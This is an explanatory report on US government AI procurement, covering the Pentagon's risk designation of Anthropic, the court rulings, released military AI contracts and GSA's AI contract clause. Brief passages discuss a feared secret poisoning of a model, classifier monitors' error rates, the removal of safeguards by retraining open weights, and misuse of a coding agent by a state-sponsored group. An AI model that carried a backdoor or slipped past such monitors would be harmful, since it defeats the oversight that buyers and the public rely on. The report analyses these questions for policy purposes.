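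The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version. Lin replied that many defence software suppliers could try the same thing. Only the department's lack of trust set Anthropic apart, and Michael had based that largely on the company's statements to the press. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand.

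She also held that the first statute did not fit the facts, because Congress wrote it to deal with an "adversary" that might sabotage a system, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. The department's own rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin left the department free to choose another supplier.

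The appeals court in Washington deferred much more to the government. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had sufficient grounds to consider Claude's continued presence in its systems a national security risk covered by the second statute, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found "ample support" for the label. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

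The two courts also described the cause of the dispute differently. Lin found that the government had acted because of Anthropic's public criticism. In its April order, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the appeals court called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for the designation. The difference matters because a government can ordinarily drop a supplier whose terms it dislikes, but the Constitution limits what it may do to a critic.

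Some of the government's conduct is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Michael was still seeking a deal the day after the designation. By April the NSA had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model, according to news reports that Lin cited. In the government's defence, an agency might reasonably use a model to find software flaws and still not want it in a system that plans attacks, but Michael did not draw that distinction in his memorandum.

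Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes. The September decision supports restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. It did not revive the president's order to civilian agencies, so Anthropic could offer those agencies a new discount a month later. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and it was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

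The designation also affected companies outside the dispute. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, and one partner moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a rival model. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. In April the appeals court had called the company's potential loss "relatively contained" compared with the danger of judges managing military purchases during a war.

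### What the released contracts show

The negotiations took place largely in private. In September 2026 the news site The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of contract documents that it had obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the original agreements with all four companies and some later amendments, many of them heavily redacted.

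The prototypes had a broad purpose: to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". They ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". All four agreements have an information-sharing provision under which data passes both ways. The supplier learns a good deal about what the military wants from AI, and the military learns about models the supplier may not have finished.

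An amendment that OpenAI signed on 27 February 2026 goes further and places company engineers inside the military. They can work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world. The amendment has a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it. The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section, though their unreleased papers may. The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' agreements on classified networks.

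Biddle reports no clauses on intellectual property, and prototype agreements need not follow the standard rules on data rights, so the public still does not know who owns the prototypes. The department published a guide to acquiring intellectual property in military AI in August 2025, and Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* argues that the department's dispute with Anthropic exposed a conflict in its strategy. Ownership and permitted use are connected because a licence that covers only some purposes limits the buyer's rights in the model, even if the supplier wrote the restrictions for safety reasons.

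The most contested document describes "OpenAI Mission Models", which would be designed for national security and have "minimal refusal rates". According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said it was not the final version. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the wording in a draft and removed it when the company objected. The Pentagon says the phrase is in none of its active contracts with OpenAI.

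According to OpenAI, the department asked for a model that would rarely refuse. Only the signed agreement could show what the department got instead, and neither side gave it to The Intercept.

### What OpenAI and eight companies agreed to

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on the day Trump and Hegseth cut off Anthropic. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI also published part of the contract, which lets the department use the system for "all lawful purposes" but adds conditions.

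The condition on weapons is narrower than the red line. It bars the system from directing autonomous weapons by itself only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Warren (2026) pointed out that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons. The department's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves officials to decide what is appropriate.

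OpenAI answers that the contract refers to today's laws and policies, so the department could not loosen the limits by rewriting its policy later. The published wording only partly supports this, because it gives the date of the weapons directive but does not tie "law, regulation, or Department policy" to any date.

The first version of the surveillance condition barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. It did not mention data that the government buys, such as phone location records, whose legal status had been unclear. On 2 March OpenAI published an addition to the contract that bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance, including "deliberate tracking" of Americans with purchased data. The NSA and the department's other intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

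Anthropic had sought similar guarantees on surveillance in its own talks, according to a report in The Atlantic cited by Fortune (2026). Within days of breaking with Anthropic, the department had therefore given OpenAI a written limit on surveillance, one of the same two subjects. The two companies may still have asked for different things, since OpenAI accepted a limit tied to existing law, while Anthropic wanted one that would apply even where existing law sets no limit.

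The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" also leave room for dispute. If analysts use the system to search purchased location data for a foreign suspect, they may learn where thousands of Americans went without intending to track them. Excluding the intelligence agencies helps less if military units do similar work, and Fortune reported that legal scholars have questioned the distinction between military and intelligence activities.

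On 1 May the department announced agreements with more companies for its classified networks. Early reports, such as Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026), counted seven. Warren lists eight: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI. Reflection had not yet publicly released a model.

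The department said these agreements allow "lawful operational use" but did not publish them. In July Senator Warren asked for the full text and any differences between the companies' terms. She also asked whether OpenAI's wording from February still applied, which was not clear from the public record. She quoted a New York Times report that some officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections.

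### Three ways to limit use

A usage policy, a contract term and a technical limit can all forbid the same thing, but they give control to different people.

| | Supplier's usage policy | Negotiated contract term | Technical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change it? | The supplier, after any notice it owes | Both sides together | Whoever trains or hosts the model |
| Who can see a breach? | Often only the government, on a closed network | The government, and the supplier if the contract gives it oversight | Whoever reads the logs and alerts |
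| Who can enforce it? | The supplier, by ending the agreement or withholding new models | Either side, by ending the contract or making a legal claim | The system, one request at a time |

Anthropic relied mainly on a usage policy. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company could not enforce the policy technically and could not directly see how the department used Claude. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for users' requests, but Anthropic could not read them. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. According to Biddle, when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the company's tools had played a part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. A supplier that does not know how the government uses its model cannot tell whether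 the government is following the policy.

A supplier might add a new restriction to its usage policy next year, but it needs the department's consent to change a negotiated term. Enforcing a term like OpenAI's ban on deliberate tracking still requires someone who can see a breach and is willing to act on it. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, but it has much to lose by doing so and might tolerate small breaches.

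Technical limits do not depend on anyone's willingness to sue. OpenAI hosts its models in the cloud with a "safety stack" that includes classifiers, which are programs that look for forbidden requests. OpenAI staff with security clearances help oversee the system. The company has not agreed to put models on "edge devices", such as the computer inside a drone, and argues that fully autonomous weapons would need this. Keeping the models in the cloud is an obstacle for a drone that has to work without a connection. It is less of an obstacle for a system that picks targets in a data centre and sends them to weapons elsewhere. The contract's wording and the classifiers would have to prevent that use.

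Classifiers also miss some violations and flag some legitimate requests. Suppose the military sends a million requests a day, and ten of them break the rules. A classifier that catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest would produce about 1,009 alerts a day, about 1,000 of them false alarms. If staff review the alerts, they need time and access to secret work. If the classifier blocks the requests automatically, about a thousand legitimate ones fail every day, perhaps during an operation. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a milder version of this problem in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix it.

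Technical limits also give the supplier the kind of continuing control that the department said it feared from Anthropic. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack and can update its classifiers. On the published evidence, the department accepted a form of this control in OpenAI's contract but called Anthropic a security risk over it, even though Anthropic could not alter a model that the department had deployed. The redacted oversight section may restrict how OpenAI uses its control.

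### Where each principle stops

Hegseth argues that the president and Congress should decide what the armed forces may do, because they are elected and Anthropic is not. If each supplier could add its own rules, a commander might have to check a different policy for every tool. A company could also refuse to support a lawful operation because its staff or investors disliked it. In the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier selling the military a critical tool and keeping control over its lawful uses.

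Some people who distrust the Pentagon share part of this concern. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept it was worrying that private companies make decisions about warfare that are the state's responsibility.

The department also had a practical complaint. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic had told officials they would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. Nobody defending a base against missiles should have to wait for a supplier's approval. But the two sides could write the exceptions into the contract in advance, so this isn't an objection to having a limit.

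The democratic argument supports buying from another supplier. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch, and by May it had eight suppliers. The argument is a much weaker reason to stop a housing agency from using Claude, or to threaten companies that do business with both Anthropic and the military. It would be stronger if only one company had a model that the country badly needed, because that company's refusal would then be close to a veto. Even then, the government would need to act under a law such as the Defense Production Act, with any safeguards Congress attached to it.

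A use can also be lawful without voters having approved it. In classified work, the executive's own lawyers usually decide what the law allows, and courts may never consider the question. Congress is elected too, but Warren was still asking for the contracts two months after the department announced them. The department has a better claim to speak for the public when Congress can read the contracts it signed.

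Anthropic's case begins with gaps in the law. Warren says the department regularly buys large commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data. Until recently, people had some protection because reading it all took so much labor. If an agency bought records on ten million people and an analyst needed an hour for each, the work would take 5,000 analysts a full year. A language model could do it in days, without any change in the law. A supplier that understands this can reasonably refuse to take part until legislators close the gaps.

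Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons is different because it depends on how well the product works. A helicopter's maker sets a maximum load based on what the helicopter can lift, and an elected government's authority doesn't change that limit. The supplier probably knows the most about how its model fails, but the military can run its own tests and may be better at judging the consequences of failure in battle. If those tests showed that a later model made fewer deadly mistakes than trained soldiers, this objection would be much weaker. Anthropic would then need a moral argument, and it has no special expertise in morality.

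A supplier's refusal also binds no one else. The department replaced Anthropic within months, so the refusal may have changed who supplies the technology more than how the military uses it. Suppliers change their policies too. OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses until about two years before the contracts became public, and Google later dropped its own ban on using AI for surveillance and weapons, according to Biddle. Lasting protection from mass surveillance requires a law that applies to every supplier and to the government's own software.

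A supplier's freedom to refuse is greatest before it signs. Once soldiers depend on a model, a sudden withdrawal could put lives at risk, so the supplier should give notice and keep the service running while the military replaces it. The government, in turn, should keep to the limits it accepted until the contract ends or both sides agree to change them. Anthropic's two limits were in the terms from the start, and the department knew about them when it signed in July 2025. The department was entitled to ask for different terms and to leave when it did not get them. The courts have disagreed about whether it could also label the company a danger to the country.

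The demand for all lawful purposes has since reached civilian purchasing, where GSA has drafted a licence on similar lines.

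## What happened when the United States wrote these aims into a standard clause?

Officials who buy AI one contract at a time have to negotiate the same points with every supplier. In 2026 GSA tried to settle many of these points at once by writing a standard clause for its contracts, GSAR 552.239-7001. The clause covers ownership, training on government data, security incidents, model changes, testing and exit. GSA published a first draft on 6 March and a second on 17 June, and the final text took effect on 19 October. During these revisions, GSA gave up several of its boldest demands but strengthened a few terms.

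### The March draft

GSA released the first draft a week after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) discusses it in that context. Two of the draft's terms bear on the dispute. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required a supplier to give the government an irrevocable licence to use its AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The system also "must not refuse" to produce outputs or analyses because of the supplier's "discretionary policies".

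The draft did not oblige suppliers to retrain a model or alter its weights, so the ban on refusals would mainly have affected the rules and filters around the model. For example, if a filter reflecting company policy blocked a federal bomb-disposal instructor's question about how a home-made device works, the supplier would have had to change the filter, but it would not have had to change a model that declined to answer because of its training.

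The licence would have let agencies use a system for new purposes without asking the supplier. An agency that bought a chatbot to summarise letters about benefits could later have used it to search social media posts, as long as the search was lawful.

The government would have owned its data, including the system's outputs, and custom developments such as fine-tuned models. The supplier would have kept its base model but could not have trained on government data or used that data to inform "strategy, operations or other business decisions". The ban on business use would have covered much of the learning from usage records that suppliers can still do under an ordinary promise not to train.

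The clause would have limited contractors to American AI, which it defined as systems "developed and produced in the United States" with no components made or controlled by a foreign entity. Read literally, that definition would have ruled out an American chatbot that relied on a small piece of open-source code from Germany.

The draft's last paragraph let an agency and a supplier agree to revise the terms on intellectual property, personal data, export and model changes for a particular order. The intellectual property terms included the lawful-purpose licence and the ban on refusals, so a supplier could have tried to negotiate those away, though it would have had to start from the government's wording instead of its own. The agency and supplier could not revise the rules on American AI and ideological bias in this way.

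### What survived until October

Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) compares the first two texts. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) compares the June draft with the October clause. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, adds detail on the final definitions. In the table, "no change reported" means that Will mentions no difference.

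| Term | March | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to use the system | Any lawful government purpose | Only the purposes and scope in the contract | No change reported |
| Refusals under supplier policy | Forbidden | Apparently dropped | No change reported |
| American AI | American systems only | "Maximize" use of US-controlled models; incidental foreign components allowed | Exceptions for some open models |
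| Supplier's background intellectual property | Keeps its base model; no clear protection for content it feeds in | Also keeps its existing content | Also keeps content developed independently of the contract |
| "Unbiased AI" | Commercial efforts to make the system truthful and neutral | Must ensure both | Reasonable efforts on accuracy and objectivity |
| Flow-down | Contractor answers for every service provider | Separate clauses for four roles | Subcontractors that handle government data |
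| Open models | No separate rules | No separate rules | Three categories, two with exceptions |
| "Government usage context" | Not defined | Not defined | Defined |
| Supplier's liability for decommissioning costs | No cap | Cap left blank for each contract | At most 25% of the affected order |
| Right to suspend use | Until the supplier fixes performance issues | Same | At any time |

GSA had probably removed the ban on refusals by June. The licence in the June draft covered only the commercially available features that an agency needed for the contract. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) raised 26 points about the draft, none concerning refusals. A trade association of federal contractors is unlikely to have overlooked such a ban.

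GSA widened the clause in one respect. The June draft had exempted models embedded in "a common commercial product, such as a word processor". The October clause covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools if the language model is a material feature and handles government data. For agencies that get their AI through office software, this change could matter more than the rules on stand-alone chatbots. The clause generally does not cover contractors' internal use of AI.

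#### Bias and the right to suspend

An executive order of July 2025 requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles", so GSA had to address the subject. Its March draft required a neutral tool that did not favour "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". The June draft left out that example but was stricter in requiring contractors to ensure neutrality rather than make commercial efforts towards it. The October clause has no neutrality rule, but calls for reasonable efforts to make the model prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty.

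The government still "reserves the right" to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", and contractors must supply documentation about the principles on request. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will (2026) in *‘Hallelujah’* that she did not know exactly what that content was. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another digital rights group, thought an official could still use the wording to pressure a supplier, but saw less room for political misuse than in the earlier drafts.

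The new right to suspend use "at any time" adds to that concern. An official who disliked a model's answers on climate policy could stop using it without proving that it had failed. But an agency that sees a model leaking personal records should not have to debate whether the leak is a performance issue before switching the model off. The right also costs some suppliers little, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's current offers have no minimum spend.

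Ending a contract for the supplier's failure is more serious for the supplier, which may then have to pay towards removing the system. If an agency cancels a $4 million order and spends $1.5 million on removal, the 25% cap means the supplier would pay at most $1 million and the agency at least $500,000. The agency may recover a smaller share of its costs when it has built a cheap tool into an expensive process. If the order was worth $200,000 and removal cost $300,000, the supplier would pay at most $50,000.

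#### What usage records reveal

From the start, the drafts let suppliers keep technical data, such as token counts, that contained no "government usage context". GSA did not define that phrase until October. According to Wiley, the phrase now means one or more records that exist because the government used the model under the contract and that either reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its nonpublic activities.

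Suppose a supplier's records contain none of the text of a trade office's requests, but show that the office sent about 300 a week all winter and 9,000 in the second week of March. The supplier could learn almost nothing from a single token count, but the whole series suggests that the office is preparing something large, and a metals trader might pay to know that. The series would probably count as government usage context, because the definition covers records taken together. The supplier could still argue that the inference is not "material", so an agency with sensitive workloads would benefit from listing examples in its contract.

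#### Three kinds of open model

The October clause distinguishes between fully open models, open-weight models and open-source components. The developer of a fully open model publishes the weights, code and training data, whereas the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights but not the training code or data. Contractors do not have to pass the foreign-control terms down to suppliers of fully open models or open-source components, but this exception does not cover open-weight models.

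Many of the strongest "open" models are only open-weight, so the exception may help fewer products than its name suggests. However, Wiley reports that the clause defines a subcontractor as a firm that supplies something for the contract and handles government data. A developer that publishes weights online and never handles an agency's data would seem to fall outside that definition. A company that runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers for an agency would meet the definition and would still have to deal with the foreign-control terms.

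### When a model changes or something goes wrong

The terms on incidents, model changes, testing and exit caused less public argument, but they are the ones an agency is most likely to need in an ordinary year.

The March draft required contractors to notify the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract, within 72 hours of discovering a confirmed or suspected security incident. They had to say what had happened, which data might be affected and when they expected to fix the problem. They also had to send daily updates until they had fixed it, and keep logs and other evidence for at least 90 days. In June, GSA kept the 72-hour deadline, the daily updates and the 90-day minimum.

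The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected that contractors already report the same incidents under several other federal schemes. It also pointed out that GSA had taken its definition of an incident from a general cybersecurity law and had not defined an AI incident. This omission matters to agencies as well as contractors. The definition easily covers stolen passwords, but it might not cover a chatbot that wrongly tells 10,000 people they cannot claim a benefit, since nobody has broken into anything.

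A separate duty covers some of these cases. Contractors must notify the government within seven days of identifying a material change that makes a model less truthful, increases its bias or weakens its safeguards. The seven days start when the contractor notices the problem. If a supplier loosens a filter on 1 March and discovers the effect on 20 March, it can wait until 27 March to tell the agency, which by then has used the weaker version for 26 days. Contractors have no duty to notify if the model was always wrong about the benefit, because nothing changed.

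#### Time to test a replacement

In all three texts, contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to let the agency try a new model before the old one is withdrawn. The agency should get at least 30 days with a major version and 15 with a minor one. This gives the agency time to run the same cases through both models and compare errors, speed and cost.

Contractors who do not control the model cannot promise as much. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), when another company decides to retire a model, the October clause requires the contractor to pass on the notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available.

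An agency's protection depends largely on the AI developer's own policy for retiring models. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later. An integrator that took the full five business days to tell its agency would have done so on 7 October, leaving 54 days, enough for a 30-day comparison. If an AI developer gave only two weeks' notice, the agency might have one week left, and the integrator would still have met its obligation.

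The government may also run its own automated tests on the version of the system that its staff use. This is more useful than a supplier's demonstration, because the same model can behave differently once an agency has added its own documents, instructions and filters. The March draft treated the government's test questions as government data and did not require officials to reveal them. It also required contractors to provide the testing tools, but by October they only had to make best efforts to do so. Zava warns that an evaluation period is of no use to a buyer that has no tests of its own.

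GSA softened the rules on agents too. In March it wanted a summary of each system's intermediate steps, the reasons for choosing one model over another, and links to every source. In the October clause, GSA asks for such a summary only to the extent that the system performs and records those steps, and describes it as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". That warning is sensible because a model's account of its own work can leave out what led to the answer.

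#### Deletion on exit

When a contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete government data and custom developments, including backups, and document the deletion in writing. The October clause names "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches". Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and software uses them to find relevant passages. They can reveal information about the original documents, so a deletion record that mentions only uploaded files would be incomplete.

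Deletion protects confidential material, but it can also destroy something the agency has paid for. Although the government owns its fine-tuned weights, the contractor must delete them unless an official directs otherwise in writing. An agency that forgets to give that direction could lose a custom model it spent $2 million on and receive a document confirming the deletion. The June draft required contractors to provide tools for moving data and custom developments elsewhere. Those tools work well for documents and chat histories, but fine-tuned weights are of little use without the base model.

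### Who asked for what

GSA took written comments on both drafts and held a public listening session in July at George Washington University's law school. It received more than 75 comments on the June draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that the October text includes changes that some industry groups had requested.

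It is harder to prove that a particular comment caused a particular change. GSA (2026) said in its notice on the March draft that it would consider comments but not formally answer them. It also did not plan to publish a line-by-line comparison of the October text. The table therefore shows where the final wording matches a request, which is weaker evidence than an explanation from GSA.

| Request | Made by | October clause |
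|---|---|---|
| Protect material that a contractor develops independently after signing | Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement | Adopted |
| Set a standard cap on decommissioning costs | The same coalition | Adopted, at 25% |
| Stop requiring notice of trivial breaches of the clause | The same coalition | Adopted: 72-hour notice of material violations only |
| Exempt backups from immediate deletion | The same coalition | Not adopted |
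| Exclude AI features in commercial products | The same coalition | Not adopted where AI is a material feature |
| Make duties follow the data | Nvidia | Adopted for flow-down |
| Protect usage records by what they reveal | Jessica Tillipman, George Washington University | Largely adopted |
| Withdraw the rule | Palantir | Not adopted |

Tillipman's proposal is the closest match to the October text. At the July session she proposed asking whether information is tied to government use, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether someone could infer how the government operates even if no single record revealed it. The October definition of usage context uses nearly the same tests. The coalition's request on independently developed material is another close match. The June draft had protected only "pre-existing" content, and GSA added content "developed independently of" the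 contract.

Nvidia, Palantir and Microsoft worried about who would be responsible for open and third-party models. The June draft assigned duties by role, including that of model developer. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) noted in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the duties could apply to firms that were not party to the main contract. Nvidia objected that a publisher of open weights might never receive government data and could not comply, so the rule would exclude open models from federal work. "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," wrote Bruce Andrews, Nvidia's chief external affairs officer.

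Palantir, which sells software platforms that run other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's model does. It also argued that GSA had no authority of its own to make a rule for the whole government.

Both companies have a point, but if neither the publisher nor the platform is responsible for a model's faults, the agency has to bear the consequences. The October clause leaves the main contractor responsible for carrying it out, but requires only "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. Suppose a contractor hosts an open model that invents legal citations because of how its developer trained it. The developer has signed nothing, and the contractor can show that it chose the model carefully. The agency's best protection is to test the model for this fault before relying on it.

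The Professional Services Council, another trade association, welcomed several of the June changes, including the narrower licence. PSC (2026) also asked for a phased timeline. GSA instead made the clause mandatory three weeks after issuing it. However, contractors who lack some of the required agent records when they win a contract may develop them later.

Commenters in October were mostly relieved. Tillipman said "Hallelujah" about the removal of most of the bias wording. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology trade group, saw many improvements but thought parts of the clause could still keep companies out of government work. Microsoft declined to comment.

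### A policy that GSA can still change

Federal agencies normally change their purchasing rules by proposing a regulation, taking public comments and publishing a final version. In June, GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) left open whether the agency would follow this process or use a deviation first. GSA chose a class deviation, an instruction that lets officials depart from the existing regulation for a whole class of contracts.

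The clause is as binding as any other term once a contract is signed, but the instruction to include it is provisional. GSA can rescind the deviation, or replace it with a regulation after another round of comments, and it has not announced dates for that process. Contracting officers could use the clause as soon as GSA issued it and had to use it from 19 October. They may add it to existing contracts at their discretion.

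GSA also planned to add the clause to its Multiple Award Schedule through an update called Refresh 34, scheduled for 6 November 2026. Inside Government Contracts (2025) explains that GSA uses such updates, together with mass modifications, to apply the same changes to every schedule contract. Without them, suppliers that joined the schedule at different times could be selling AI on different terms.

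Palantir's objection about authority remains unresolved. The deviation formally covers GSA's contracts, but agencies across the government buy through them. Alston & Bird (2026) described the June draft as intended for GSA's government-wide contracts, including the schedule and OASIS+, a set of contracts for professional services. The clause does not automatically apply when an agency buys AI under its own contract or when the Defense Department signs an other transaction agreement.

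### How much the government could insist on

When the clause applies, it overrides conflicting supplier terms, including those a user accepts by clicking a button. A small agency negotiating alone could hardly get a frontier developer to agree to this. GSA did so by presenting the same text to every seller on its contracts, and it kept most of the clause's terms on data, testing and exit despite objections.

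Several of GSA's retreats reflect resellers' lack of control over the models more than how hard GSA bargained. Resellers cannot promise that a developer will keep an old model running, however much the government spends with them. If GSA had insisted, they would have had to refuse the contract or sign a promise they could not keep. Promising "best efforts" is more honest in those cases, but leaves the agency with little remedy when the developer does not cooperate.

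The loss of the lawful-purpose licence is harder to explain. The companies' bargaining power is probably not the reason, because the Defense Department announced agreements for "lawful operational use" with eight companies in May, the month before GSA published its narrower draft. The department was negotiating directly with particular companies over classified work, while GSA was writing for a whole catalogue of suppliers, many of which do not set the rules for the models they sell. GSA may also have decided that an agency buying AI to help with its letters did not need a licence for every lawful purpose.

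Some companies warned that they might pursue government contracts outside GSA if the June terms were kept. The largest developers have stayed with GSA so far. Anthropic announced its 40% discount through GSA eight days after the clause took effect, and OpenAI's current offer runs to the end of 2028. These decisions suggest that both companies could accept the final terms, though the public announcements do not show whether either negotiated exceptions. The decisions are also poor evidence about smaller firms, which have fewer lawyers to work out what the clause requires.

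Suppliers may also have accepted the terms and included the cost in their prices. A company that expects to spend more on deletion records and testing tools can offer a smaller discount, and the agency would not know why. To find out, GSA could ask bidders to price an order with and without the more expensive terms.

The coalition also made a more ambitious proposal, that GSA negotiate government terms directly with the frontier developers and publish a list of those that had agreed. Contractors would then not each have to negotiate the terms, a task they did not want, and the government would be making its demands to the companies that can meet them. GSA already negotiates prices with the same developers through OneGov, and it could ask for guaranteed notice and testing time in those talks.

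## Where do the four aims conflict, and how can a buyer choose?

Even GSA, which buys for a very large customer, had to narrow its clause after suppliers objected. Most public bodies have less bargaining power, so a buyer that wants a low price, ownership, control and safety will usually have to give up some of one to get more of another.

### What strict terms cost

A supplier that has to keep government data separate, hand over custom work and help agencies switch to another supplier may need to maintain a separate version of its product. It spreads the cost of that version over fewer customers, and some suppliers decide not to bid. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Industry Response to Proposed GSAR Clause 552.239-7001* (2026) warned that GSA's March draft would push agencies towards "Government-unique AI solutions" that cost more and might do less. *GSA and the Basic Safeguarding of Artificial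 Intelligence Systems*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, predicted fewer suppliers, slower updates and higher prices.

The Chamber represents sellers and gave no figures. The think tank also cited a GAO finding that restrictive licences had raised agencies' cloud costs and reduced their choice of provider. A buyer that accepts a supplier's restrictive licence to keep the price down may therefore pay more later.

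Better evidence exists on how the number of bidders affects price. The European Commission's *Against lock-in* (2013) cites a study in which doubling the number of bidders lowered the contract value by about 9%. If that held for AI, a clause that cut the field from eight bidders to four would raise the price of a $10 million contract to about $11 million, so the clause would have to be worth at least $1 million to the buyer. Going from two bidders to one would have the same effect. Agence Europe's *European Commission’s evaluation of EU public procurement rules is mixed* reports that the share of EU tenders with only one bid has risen.

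The link between the number of bidders and the price isn't always clear. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026) examines Colombian contracts that clustered at the threshold for a full tender. They drew 3.5 bidders on average, against 7.0 for contracts just above it, yet their final values were further below officials' estimates. That comparison is hard to interpret because some officials adjust their estimates to avoid a tender. Nobody seems to have measured how data or ownership clauses change bids for AI contracts.

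### Control against capability and oversight

The capability a public body loses by running a model itself depends on the task. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated attack with 32 steps. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest closed models in six or seven. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would see a smaller gap.

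A security team that looks for flaws before attackers find them would notice the difference. But as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, much routine security work, such as sorting logs and reviewing code, does not need the best model. Most office work probably doesn't need it either.

Local control can also cost more without making a government much more independent. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and Curtis, 2026) warns that companies now sell "sovereign" AI as a product and may define the word to suit themselves. About 70% of the national AI projects in one index have a foreign partner, usually American. A ministry that pays extra for a sovereign service should therefore ask which decisions the foreign supplier can no longer make.

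Self-hosting also removes the supplier's monitoring. A company that runs a model for thousands of customers can detect misuse that its customers would miss. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a state-sponsored group using its coding agent to spy on about 30 organisations. If an intruder took over an official's account on a self-hosted model, only the ministry's own staff could notice. Safeguards inside the model offer limited protection, because anyone who holds the weights can remove those safeguards by retraining the model. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint tests.

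However, monitoring misuse requires someone to examine what officials type, which the ministry may want to hide from a foreign supplier. The ministry can do the monitoring itself, but it then needs staff to watch for unusual activity and strict limits on what each account can reach. The price of a rented service normally covers part of that work.

### Limits on use and the power to enforce them

Unrestricted use conflicts with a supplier's safety limits because filters often check only the request, not who sent it. A filter loose enough for a biodefence laboratory will also let through requests from a disgruntled employee using a colleague's login. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also warned that the "any lawful" licence might make suppliers liable for uses they had not designed or tested their systems for.

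A buyer can limit the supplier's control with a right to keep or return to an earlier version of the model. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) notes that guidance for public buyers increasingly stresses such rights, but argues that they are not enough alone. A ministry that freezes a version knows what to expect from it, but also keeps any weaknesses that the supplier fixes in later versions.

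Heavy reliance on one supplier makes every safety term harder to enforce, because the buyer's last resort is to end the contract. If ending it would delay a ministry's pension payments by a month, the supplier can be fairly sure the ministry will tolerate a missed deadline for reporting an incident.

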